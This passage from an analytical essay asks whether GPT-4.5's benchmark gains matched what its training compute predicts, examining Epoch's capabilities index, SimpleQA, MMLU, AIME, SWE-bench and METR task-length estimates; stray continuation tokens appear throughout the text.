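| 6 times | 36 times | 360 times | 1.3 |
| 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times | 1.5 |
| 16 times | 256 times | 2,560 times | 1.7 |

The higher figures are a poor guide to how much GPT-4.5 should have improved. MIRI's estimate is of catch-up progress, which is how quickly later models can match an existing level of performance with less compute. A company can catch up partly by training on a stronger model's outputs, but that doesn't help much when it is building the strongest model itself.

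Multiplying raw compute by an efficiency gain may also count some of the improvement twice. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16 FLOP. If other innovations also help more at larger scales, part of the measured yearly efficiency gain comes from companies using more compute, and a forecast that multiplies the two would overestimate the improvement.

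### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Testing either method on one benchmark at a time gives very noisy results. The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this noise by combining 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, and gives scores for 264 models. The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, outside leaderboards and developers' reports. The index includes GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, so it is not wholly independent of the GPQA result.

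A statistical procedure fits the S-shaped formula from Ho and colleagues' paper to all the scores at once, estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope. A simple average would not work, because few models have scores on all the same benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, their scores on B link them. Other models with scores on both A and C help show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

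A benchmark's slope determines how much improvement a given rise in score implies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. A 5-percentage-point rise in score therefore implies a bigger improvement on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI.

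Before the fit, Epoch AI rescales each multiple-choice test so that guessing scores zero, and adjusts the maximum where it knows the share of faulty questions. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and measures other models relative to them. The fit doesn't use training compute, so comparing the index with compute avoids the circularity of Epoch AI's benchmark-based compute estimates.

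### GPT-4.5's gain on the index

In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137.6, with a 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4. Ho and colleagues have published a relation between capability and compute that gives an expected gain to compare this with:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures the return on compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. They estimated k within three model families so that methods stayed roughly constant. They got 0.18 for the first Llama models, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, with an average of 0.168.

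These figures use the paper's original scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. That gap of 0.84 corresponds to 20 points on the current index, so one old unit equals about 24 points. After this rough conversion, a tenfold increase in compute adds 6.6 points on the Llama 3.1 slope, 9.2 on the average slope and 11.0 on the Llama 2 slope. The expected gains below use the middle compute estimates, which put GPT-4.5's training compute at about 12 times that of GPT-4 or GPT-4o and 7 times that of Llama 3.1 405B.

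| Earlier model | Index score (90% interval) | Gain to GPT-4.5 | Expected, Llama 3.1 slope | Expected, average slope | Expected, Llama 2 slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 (120.8 to 130.1) | 11.4 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.9 (116.0 to 124.2) | 15.7 | 7.2 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2 to 130.7) | 8.8 | 7.1 | 9.9 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 129.0 (124.7 to 130.8) | 8.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |

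GPT-4.5 scored 8.8 points higher than GPT-4o, the baseline closest to it in methods. The trend predicts a gain of 7 to 12 points for its compute. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the true gain is probably between 5.5 and 14 points. That range is consistent with the trend, but also with a moderate shortfall or excess.

The prediction depends on the choice of slope, and neither end of the range is clearly right. Ho and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 slope less because it is much lower than the others and they could not explain why. Meta's use of its largest model to improve the smaller ones may partly explain the difference. But the steeper slope requires a much longer extrapolation, because the largest Llama 2 model had about 1/340 of GPT-4.5's compute.

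A rough fit to the current scores of the three Llama 3.1 models avoids converting between scales and gives a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in training compute. Extrapolating from the 405-billion-parameter model at this slope gives a predicted score of 135.7 for GPT-4.5, about 2 points below its actual score. This slope is also very uncertain, because the interval for the 8-billion-parameter model runs from 104 to 121.

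GPT-4.5's gain over the original GPT-4 depends on which GPT-4 snapshot it is compared with. The June version scores 4 points lower than the March version, but the difference may come from the tests rather than the models, because Epoch AI could run its own tests only on the June version. Against either version, GPT-4.5 improved by at least about as much as raw compute alone would predict.

The result is less favourable if the expected gain also includes two years of better methods. A 160-fold increase in effective compute should add 14.5 points on the Llama 3.1 slope and 20 on the average slope. GPT-4.5 gained 11.4 points over the March version and 15.7 over the June version, so it is on trend only when compared with the June version on the Llama 3.1 slope. On the average slope, its gain corresponds to a 17- to 50-fold increase in effective compute.

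Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4 tests the assumption that efficiency improves fourfold a year on OpenAI's own models. If the two models used about the same amount of compute, GPT-4o's whole gain came from better methods. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and scored 2.6 points higher than GPT-4's March version and 6.9 points higher than its June version. On the average slope, those gains imply that efficiency improved 1.7-fold or 4.4-fold a year. So fourfold is plausible with the June baseline but too high with the March one.

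These gains have been stable as Epoch AI has added data. In an earlier version of the index, published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4.5 was also 11.4 points above the March GPT-4 and 8.8 above GPT-4o, with wider intervals. A more basic objection is that the size of a point depends on the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Epoch AI says equal gaps should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. If they are not, a slope measured on Llama models scoring between 115 and 129 may not apply to the step from 129 to 138.

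Benchmark tuning could also distort the comparison with Llama. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If Meta did so, the Llama models' scores overstate their general ability, and GPT-4.5's real lead over them is larger than the benchmarks show.

The index also helps explain why a gain of the expected size impressed so few people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, had reached 135.8 three weeks earlier, less than 2 points below GPT-4.5. The best models without reasoning training had been improving by about 6 points a year, and Epoch AI's trend for them was at 135.6 on the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Reasoning models such as o1 already scored higher than GPT-4.5.

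## Factual recall: SimpleQA and other knowledge tests

Recall of obscure facts is one of the areas where GPT-4.5 improved most. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of such facts, it answered 62.5% of questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. This gain of 24 percentage points is about what one would expect from roughly 12 times the training compute. The gain is somewhat inflated because OpenAI built the test from questions that GPT-4 models had trouble with.

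### The questions and the scores

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA as 4,326 short questions, each with one answer that doesn't change over time. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The people OpenAI hired to write the questions had to link to a web page that supported each answer. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched.

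A ChatGPT model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with the grader on two. They estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, mostly because the wording is ambiguous or good sources conflict.

OpenAI published the scores in the first two columns when it launched GPT-4.5. The last column comes from OpenAI's *simple-evals* library. All figures are percentages.

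| Model | Correct, launch post | Incorrect, launch post | Correct, *simple-evals* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | – | – | 24.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 61.8 | 38.8 to 40.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| o1 | 47 | 44 | 42.6 |
| o3-mini | 15 | 80.3 | 13.0 to 13.8 |

With this many questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gain. More frequent guessing can't explain it either, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both attempted nearly every question. OpenAI's table has no SimpleQA score for the original GPT-4, but GPT-4.5 scored 38 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model with a score.

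### Why recall depends on size

A model can sometimes solve a physics problem by reasoning, but it can name the winner of a 2010 award only if it has stored the name in its parameters. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews two measurements of how much parameters can store. Models trained on invented biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter, and models trained on random sequences stored about 3.6. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that picking out an organisation's founding year from about 500 plausible years takes about 9 bits, which would fill four or five parameters at 2 bits each. Real models store less than the limit because most obscure facts appear only a few times in training and the parameters are needed for other things too.

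Li tested recall with 1,311 questions, from well-known facts to very obscure ones. Among 93 open-weight models, scores rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Letting a model reason before answering added only 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models, and helped in just 18 of them. OpenAI's reasoning models also gained more on graduate-level science questions than on recall. o3-mini beat GPT-4.5 on the science questions but got only about 15% on SimpleQA. o1 beat GPT-4o by 22 to 30 points on the science questions, depending on the version of GPT-4o, but by only 3 to 9 points on SimpleQA.

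Extra parameters also help recall more than some other skills. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and compared different ways of dividing the same compute between model size and training text. The best models for knowledge questions were larger and trained on less text than the best models for code. This difference remained when they changed how much of the training text was relevant to each skill.

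Recall also isolates the effect of scale fairly well, because better methods seem to raise it less than they raise other benchmark scores. Li found that the scores of open-weight models of a given size rose by only 0.13 points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4.1 mini, released two months after GPT-4.5, came within a few points of it on the science questions but scored only 16.8% on SimpleQA, according to OpenAI.

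GPT-4.5's lead on SimpleQA also lasted longer. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models that September, including GPT-5. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 55% on the original questions, with a slightly different grading prompt.

### How large a gain to expect

The Llama 3.1 models would again be a good comparison, but OpenAI's table gives no SimpleQA scores for them. The closest substitute is a test in *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and accurate. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters got 30% of its references fully correct, the 70-billion model 63% and the 405-billion model 72%.

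On an S-shaped curve, the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. They rise by 1.06 for each tenfold increase in compute across the three Llama models, but by only 0.53 between the two larger ones. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% corresponds to log-odds of −0.48. Adding the rise expected at each rate from 12 times the compute gives the first two predictions below.

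The other two use parameters instead of compute. Smith and colleagues fitted a curve to 16 models from four families, and on that curve log-odds rise by 1.48 for each tenfold increase in parameters. If OpenAI divided the extra compute evenly between model size and training text, GPT-4.5 would have about 3.5 times as many parameters as GPT-4o. Nathan Lambert guessed five times, but he was comparing it with GPT-4.

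| Basis for the prediction | Predicted score | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All three Llama models, 12 times the compute | 66% | 28 points |
| Two larger Llama models, 12 times the compute | 52% | 14 points |
| 16 models, 3.5 times the parameters | 58% | 20 points |
| 16 models, 5 times the parameters | 63% | 25 points |
| GPT-4.5's actual result | 62.5% | 24 points |

The actual gain is well inside the range, towards the upper end. The 14-point prediction is probably too low, because models in the reference test chose which papers to name. The papers that the smallest of these Llama models recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the largest. The largest model named lesser-known papers and also got more of them right, but the score reflects only the second improvement.

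All four predictions assume that scores on SimpleQA rise with scale about as fast as scores on scholarly references, which nobody has checked. Scores on an older recall test rose somewhat more slowly. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024) reports that the first LLaMA models scored 35% with 7 billion parameters and 52% with 65 billion, a gain of about 18 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

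A model's parameter count can also grow without a proportional increase in training compute. In mixture-of-experts models, training compute depends on the active parameters, but Li found that total parameters predicted recall better. OpenAI could therefore have increased GPT-4.5's capacity to store facts by adding experts, without using much more compute. A strong recall score is good evidence that the model was very large, but weaker evidence that it improved as much as expected for its training compute.

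### Questions chosen because GPT-4 models failed them

SimpleQA's question writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each question they wrote, and had to write a different question if all four were right. For most of the project, all four were GPT-4 models of various dates, and Wei and colleagues say they designed the questions to be hard for GPT-4o. This lowers GPT-4o's score more than GPT-4.5's, because GPT-4.5's answers were not used to select the questions.

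The effect on the gain depends on how many draft questions OpenAI threw out, which the paper does not report. Suppose the share was d, and that both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would have answered all of those easy questions correctly. A model's score on the full set of drafts would then be:

score on all drafts = (1 − d) × SimpleQA score + d × 100%

The gain shrinks by the same share, d, but the expected gain also shrinks because GPT-4o would start from a higher score, where the S-shaped curve is flatter. The last column applies the two Llama slopes to the new starting points.

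| Share of drafts thrown out | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | Gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62.5% | 24 points | 14 to 28 points |
| One third | 59% | 75% | 16 points | 13 to 23 points |
| Half | 69% | 81% | 12 points | 11 to 18 points |

So even if OpenAI's selection had doubled the apparent gain, GPT-4.5 would still be on trend, though nearer the bottom of the range.

This calculation covers only the loss of easy questions. GPT-4 models may also share particular gaps in their knowledge, and the selection would have filled the test with questions about those gaps. A later model trained on different text could then score higher without knowing more overall. Wei and colleagues checked for this by testing Anthropic's models, which weren't used to select the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 28.9% correctly, so the questions were hard for a model from outside OpenAI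 too. But it declined to answer 35% of them. It got 44.5% of the questions it attempted right, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o, which suggests that the selection did hurt GPT-4o somewhat.

Models that decline to answer can badly distort these comparisons. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the test's questions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models to guess and retired its older scores.

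SimpleQA Verified is a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. Haas and colleagues at Google removed wrong answers and near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. When choosing among similar questions, however, they favoured ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. Even this lighter filter seems to have lowered GPT-4o's score, which fell by 3.5 points from the original set to the new one, while the average model's score barely changed. Scores in this test combine overall accuracy with accuracy on attempted questions.

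Their results don't include GPT-4.5, and neither does Li's main table of closed models. Li chose questions using models from companies other than OpenAI, and on that test GPT-4 scored 68.6%, slightly above GPT-4o's 65.4%. On SimpleQA, GPT-4 Turbo scored about 15 points below GPT-4o. Some of that gap may therefore come from how SimpleQA's questions were selected rather than from a difference in knowledge, so GPT-4.5's 38-point gain over GPT-4 Turbo is a poor guide to what scaling achieved. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another recall test that kept only questions models found difficult, so newer tests can have the same problem.

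### PersonQA

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) also reports results on PersonQA, a test of recall of publicly available facts about people. GPT-4o scored 28%, o1 55% and GPT-4.5 78%. GPT-4.5's 50-point gain over GPT-4o is twice its gain on SimpleQA, but much of it probably has little to do with scale. o1 had the same test loss as GPT-4o, so the two models probably stored similar knowledge, yet o1 scored almost twice as high. GPT-4o must have failed to recall many facts it had stored, or declined to give them. GPT-4.5's 23-point lead over o1 is a better estimate of what the larger model added.

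OpenAI describes PersonQA as a test meant to elicit hallucinations and doesn't explain how it chose the questions. It may have selected these for difficulty too, so we can't use PersonQA to determine how much selection inflated the SimpleQA result.

### Multilingual MMLU

On a version of the MMLU exam that professional translators put into 14 languages for OpenAI, GPT-4.5 scored 85.1% and GPT-4o 81.5%. The gain of 3.6 points was much smaller than the 24 on SimpleQA, but there was less room to improve because GPT-4o already answered most of the questions correctly. The error rate fell from 18.5% to 14.9%, a reduction of about a fifth, compared with about two fifths on SimpleQA.

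Faulty questions can make the improvement look even smaller. If 5% of the answers in the key were wrong, for example, avoidable errors would fall by more than a quarter, from 13.5% to 9.9%.

The ceiling doesn't fully explain GPT-4.5's small gain on multilingual MMLU. On SimpleQA, the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.7. The same increase from 81.5% on MMLU, after allowing for lucky guesses, would have taken GPT-4.5 to about 92%, a gain of 10 points rather than 3.6. Higher scores were also possible, since o1 averaged 87.7% across the same languages. MMLU covers standard exam subjects, where GPT-4o probably knew most of the facts already and reasoning helps with many of the remaining questions, so a model that remembers more facts has less to gain.

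Llama's scores on the English test also suggest that GPT-4.5 improved a little less than expected. The 405-billion Llama 3.1 model made 37% fewer errors than the 70-billion model (11.4% versus 18.0%) with six times the compute. In OpenAI's *simple-evals* table, GPT-4.5 made 28% fewer errors than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (9.2% versus 12.8%) with about twelve times the compute. That reduction ranges from 19% to 36% depending on the version of GPT-4o, so the shortfall could be anywhere from negligible to substantial.

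## Mathematics, coding and long tasks

GPT-4.5 recalled far more facts than OpenAI's reasoning models, but those models easily beat it at competition mathematics and on the best-known coding test. Compared with GPT-4o, it improved a lot in mathematics and only a little in coding. None of these tests has a trend line as good as Epoch AI's for GPQA Diamond. The closest alternative is a rough fit between training compute and the length of task a model can complete. GPT-4.5 is slightly above that fit when the original GPT-4 is used as the baseline.

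### OpenAI's scores

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a problem with it, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. SWE-Lancer Diamond consists of freelance software jobs that paid $500,800 in total. Depending on the job, the model either writes the code or picks the best of several proposed solutions.

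OpenAI published scores for all three tests when it launched GPT-4.5. In April 2025 it published a second set, with a later version of GPT-4o, in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. In both sets, o3-mini ran at its "high" setting, which makes it generate more reasoning before answering.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o, February | GPT-4o, April | o1, April | o3-mini, February | o3-mini, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
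| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 9.3% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.0% | 30.7% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, tasks | 32.6% | 23.3% | – | – | 10.8% | – |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond, earnings | $186,125 | $138,750 | $163,000 | $160,000 | $89,625 | $90,000 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so GPT-4.5's score is equivalent to 11 right answers and GPT-4o's to about 3. The standard error of a score p on n questions is at most:

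√(p × (1 − p) / n)

This gives standard errors of 8.8 percentage points for GPT-4.5 and 5.3 for GPT-4o. If the errors are independent, the gain of 27.4 points has a standard error of 10.3 and a 95% interval from about 7 to 48 points. GPT-4.5 was almost certainly better at this kind of problem, but thirty questions are too few to tell whether the improvement was moderate or enormous. The gain over the later GPT-4o is 23.6 points.

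GPT-4o started from very different scores on these tests, so odds are a better way to compare the gains. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 5.7 on AIME (3.8 against the later GPT-4o), 2.7 on SimpleQA, 1.6 on SWE-Lancer, and 1.4 on SWE-bench Verified (1.2 against the later GPT-4o). This is only a rough guide, because benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with capability, but the coding gains look small.

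The SWE-bench gain may be partly due to chance. OpenAI ran the test on 477 tasks, so the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-4.5's lead of 7.3 points over the first GPT-4o score is more than twice the standard error, but its lead of 4.8 points over the second is less than twice. A version of GPT-4.5 without its final safety measures scored 35%, so changes made after pre-training shifted the result by 3 points.

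GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April, isn't a reasoning model either, yet it scored 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 16.6 points above GPT-4.5. (The announcement's text says 26.6 points, but its own table contradicts this.) OpenAI says GPT-4.1 improved on GPT-4o because it is better at exploring a codebase, finishing the task and writing code that runs. A developer can train these skills directly. GPT-4.5's gain may have been small because a model doesn't learn them very well from ten times as much text or from having ten times the parameters.

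GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on AIME, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6%. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of either, but it charged $2 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5, so GPT-4.1 is probably a much smaller model. When it announced GPT-4.1, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its API that July because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better in many important areas and was far cheaper.

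SWE-Lancer is the only one of these tests on which GPT-4.5 beat both o1 and o3-mini. GPT-4.5 earned $186,125 on it, but only $41,625 of that came from writing code, and the rest came from choosing between proposals. It solved 20% of the coding jobs and chose correctly in 44% of the others. OpenAI reports higher scores for deep research, its web-research agent, which solved about 46% of the coding jobs and chose correctly in about 51% of the others. GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o fell from about $47,000 to $23,000 when OpenAI used the later version of GPT-4o.

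### Whether GPT-4.5 scored ten times higher than GPT-4 on SWE-bench

One defence of GPT-4.5 probably relies on a very low early score for GPT-4. The defence is that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench, so extra pre-training must still have been helping as much as before. GPT-4's lowest score in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) is 2.7%, and GPT-4.5's 38.0% is 14 times that.

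GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold, the software that connects a model to a task. This scaffold retrieved files that seemed relevant and gave them to the model. On the same test, GPT-4 scored 28.3% with CodeR, a more elaborate scaffold that divides the work among several agents. Better software therefore raised GPT-4's score by a factor of 10.5, as large as the whole improvement claimed for pre-training.

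The two models also took different versions of the test. GPT-4's scores are from SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original tasks, while GPT-4.5's are from SWE-bench Verified. To make Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the original tasks, and it discarded 68.3% of them because of vague descriptions, unfair tests or other faults. One discarded task required the model to reproduce the exact wording of a warning that the task description never mentioned. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original test and 33.2% on Verified with its best scaffold. OpenAI says the difference between Lite and Verified is smaller, but it still favours GPT-4.5.

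So the comparison isn't fair. GPT-4.5's score is only 1.3 times GPT-4's best, and it probably comes from an easier version of the test. Even that ratio has problems, because the scaffolds differed and OpenAI says only "GPT-4", which could mean GPT-4 Turbo. A proper comparison would run the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 on Verified with the same software.

Scaffolds affect the newer models' scores too. OpenAI labelled its February coding scores "best internal performance", and o3-mini's score fell from 61.0% to 49.3% between the two tables. That drop is bigger than GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4o. Epoch AI considers the scaffold as important to a SWE-bench Verified score as the model. It also rates the risk of contamination as high, since the tasks come from public code that models may have trained on, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A score on this test is weak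 evidence of the return on pre-training unless everything else stays the same.

### METR's estimate

The evaluation group METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. The shortest took a person about a second and the longest around 30 hours. Models then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each model's results:

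ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and α and β are constants for that model. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. It measures how hard the tasks are for people, not how long the model works on them. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples.

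Before GPT-4.5's release, METR had seven days to test an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, of the model. In the system card, OpenAI reports a time horizon of around 30 minutes from that test and places the model's performance between GPT-4o's and o1's.

This may be an underestimate. According to the system card, METR ran quick experiments with a scaffold optimised for o1. A normal evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, including time to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. The system card said METR would publish more details later, but METR's update log has no entry for GPT-4.5 from March 2025 to May 2026, so the card may contain the only published estimate.

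### Task length and training compute

In 2025, the blog post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* matched METR's time horizons with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Its fitted line amounts to:

time horizon ∝ (training compute)^0.694

A tenfold increase in compute is therefore associated with a task length about 4.9 times as long (10^0.694). In the post's analysis of only four GPT models, the exponent fell to 0.509 and the multiple to 3.2.

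*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates the original GPT-4's time horizon at 4 minutes. On the middle estimates, GPT-4.5 used 12.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4. The table starts from 4 minutes and includes METR's trend, in which the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months.

| Basis for the prediction | GPT-4.5's time horizon |
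|---|---|
| Four GPT models, 12.5 times the compute | 14 minutes |
| All the models in the fit, 12.5 times the compute | 23 minutes |
| Doubling every seven months since GPT-4 | 41 minutes |
| METR's estimate | about 30 minutes |

GPT-4.5's horizon was 7.5 times GPT-4's, somewhat more than either compute fit predicts. The trend over time predicts a larger increase, but that trend follows the best models at each date, regardless of how developers trained them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same week as GPT-4.5, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

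The compute fit is too loose for more than a rough verdict. Its R² is 0.73, so compute accounts for 73% of the variation in task length on a logarithmic scale. The main fit predicts 12 minutes if GPT-4.5 used 5 times GPT-4's compute and 42 minutes if it used 30 times as much. METR's estimate of 30 minutes is well within that range. The estimates for the two models also come from different versions of METR's test, with GPT-4's 4 minutes based on a later set of 228 tasks.

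A more serious flaw is that the fit attributes gains from better methods to compute. The post notes that Alibaba's Qwen2 72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could complete much longer tasks. It also found that release date predicted task length better than compute did. Several important models are missing because Epoch AI had no compute figures for o1 or o3 and METR had no horizons for the Grok or Llama models. One commenter objected to putting reasoning models on the same line as other models. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above a line through the older GPT models, and their total compute doesn't show how much went into reasoning training.

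*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a cleaner test because it compares models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where methods hardly changed. The length of task a model could complete again rose roughly as a power of training compute, and a single slope for both families gave an R² of 0.906. The trend flattened at the highest levels of compute, which may be partly because Meta trained its larger Llama models on the same text as the smaller ones. Adjusting for how efficiently each model's compute was divided between model size and training data raised the R² to 0.949. The data are limited because the team tested the Llama models on METR's tasks less carefully than METR normally would and inferred other task lengths from benchmark scores.

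Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. That makes them about 12 times as efficient over the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, an increase similar to that in raw compute. In their model, multiplying either one by a given amount has the same effect, so extra compute alone would have lengthened GPT-4.5's horizon by a factor of about 2.7, and better algorithms by another 2.7. A fivefold gain is therefore too much to expect from ten times the compute alone.

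Another problem is that METR's formula for a model's horizon assumes tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as they get longer for people. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 models. They found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon across most of that range, and going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

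GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4, from 4 minutes to 30, falls almost entirely within this flat region, so the 7.5-fold increase probably overstates the improvement. A fit that averages over all task lengths should also predict too small an increase in that region, so it is not very impressive that GPT-4.5 beat the fit's prediction by a few minutes. METR's result is good evidence against a large shortfall in GPT-4.5's ability to complete long tasks, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

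### Reasoning training as a multiple of compute

Reasoning models made much larger gains on the same tests. On AIME, GPT-4.5 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4o, while o3-mini scored 78 points higher than GPT-4o. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the final answer and reward the attempts that got it right. The trained model also writes out its working at length before it answers, which gives it a chance to notice and correct mistakes.

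Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* expresses this advantage as a multiple of pre-training compute. As in its benchmark-based compute estimates, Epoch AI used a fitted curve, this time through OpenAI's GPT models, to estimate how much compute would normally produce o1's score. It then divided that amount by GPT-4o's compute.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI would have needed a model with about nine times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond through pre-training alone. Across the models and mathematics tests it tried, the multiple was also around 10, but individual estimates ranged from roughly 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied probably used less than 20% more training compute than their base models.

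The figure of nine can be checked against GPT-4.5, which used about 12 times GPT-4o's compute and so should have slightly outscored o1 on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's tests, it scored 7 to 8 points below o1. Either GPT-4.5 scored below the curve through OpenAI's models, or nine is too low.

The second explanation is more likely. OpenAI's methods improved from one GPT model to the next, and a curve through those models includes that improvement in the effect of compute. The curve is therefore too steep and understates the extra compute needed to reach o1's score. Epoch AI warns that ignoring such progress could lead it to underestimate the gain from reasoning. Its GPQA trend line for models from many companies is much flatter and implies a multiple of more than 200. The first explanation could still be partly right, because the estimates of GPT-4o's compute are so uncertain.

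Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without its extended thinking mode, to its predecessor and found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so a developer that saves training compute this way uses some of the saved compute whenever someone runs the model.

In September 2025, Epoch AI gave a similar estimate in terms of cost. It said reasoning techniques let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 has $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With reasoning techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training would perform as well, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch AI describes these figures as rough and based on limited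 data.

The example also shows why OpenAI changed its priorities. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget costs an extra $4 million, while tripling a $200 million pre-training budget costs an extra $400 million. Even if a tenfold increase in pre-training compute was still as useful as it had always been, it could have been a poor use of money.

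### Below trend or overtaken

Testing whether GPT-4.5 was below trend requires comparing it with models trained in much the same way on less compute. o3-mini's 87.3% on AIME doesn't help with that test, because o3-mini is a reasoning model. The score is relevant to a different claim, that a cheaper method had overtaken the trend. If OpenAI had never invented reasoning models, GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o would have been just as large, and many people would probably have found it more impressive.

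On the first claim, the AIME and time-horizon results show no sign of a large shortfall. SWE-bench Verified is the best evidence for one, since a gain of 5 to 7 points is small for a model with about 12 times the compute. But without a trend line for that test, we can't tell how large the gain should have been, and GPT-4.1's much higher score suggests that OpenAI hadn't trained GPT-4.5 very well for this kind of work. Ord's wider argument that the practical returns to each tenfold increase in compute have fallen also concerns the first claim.

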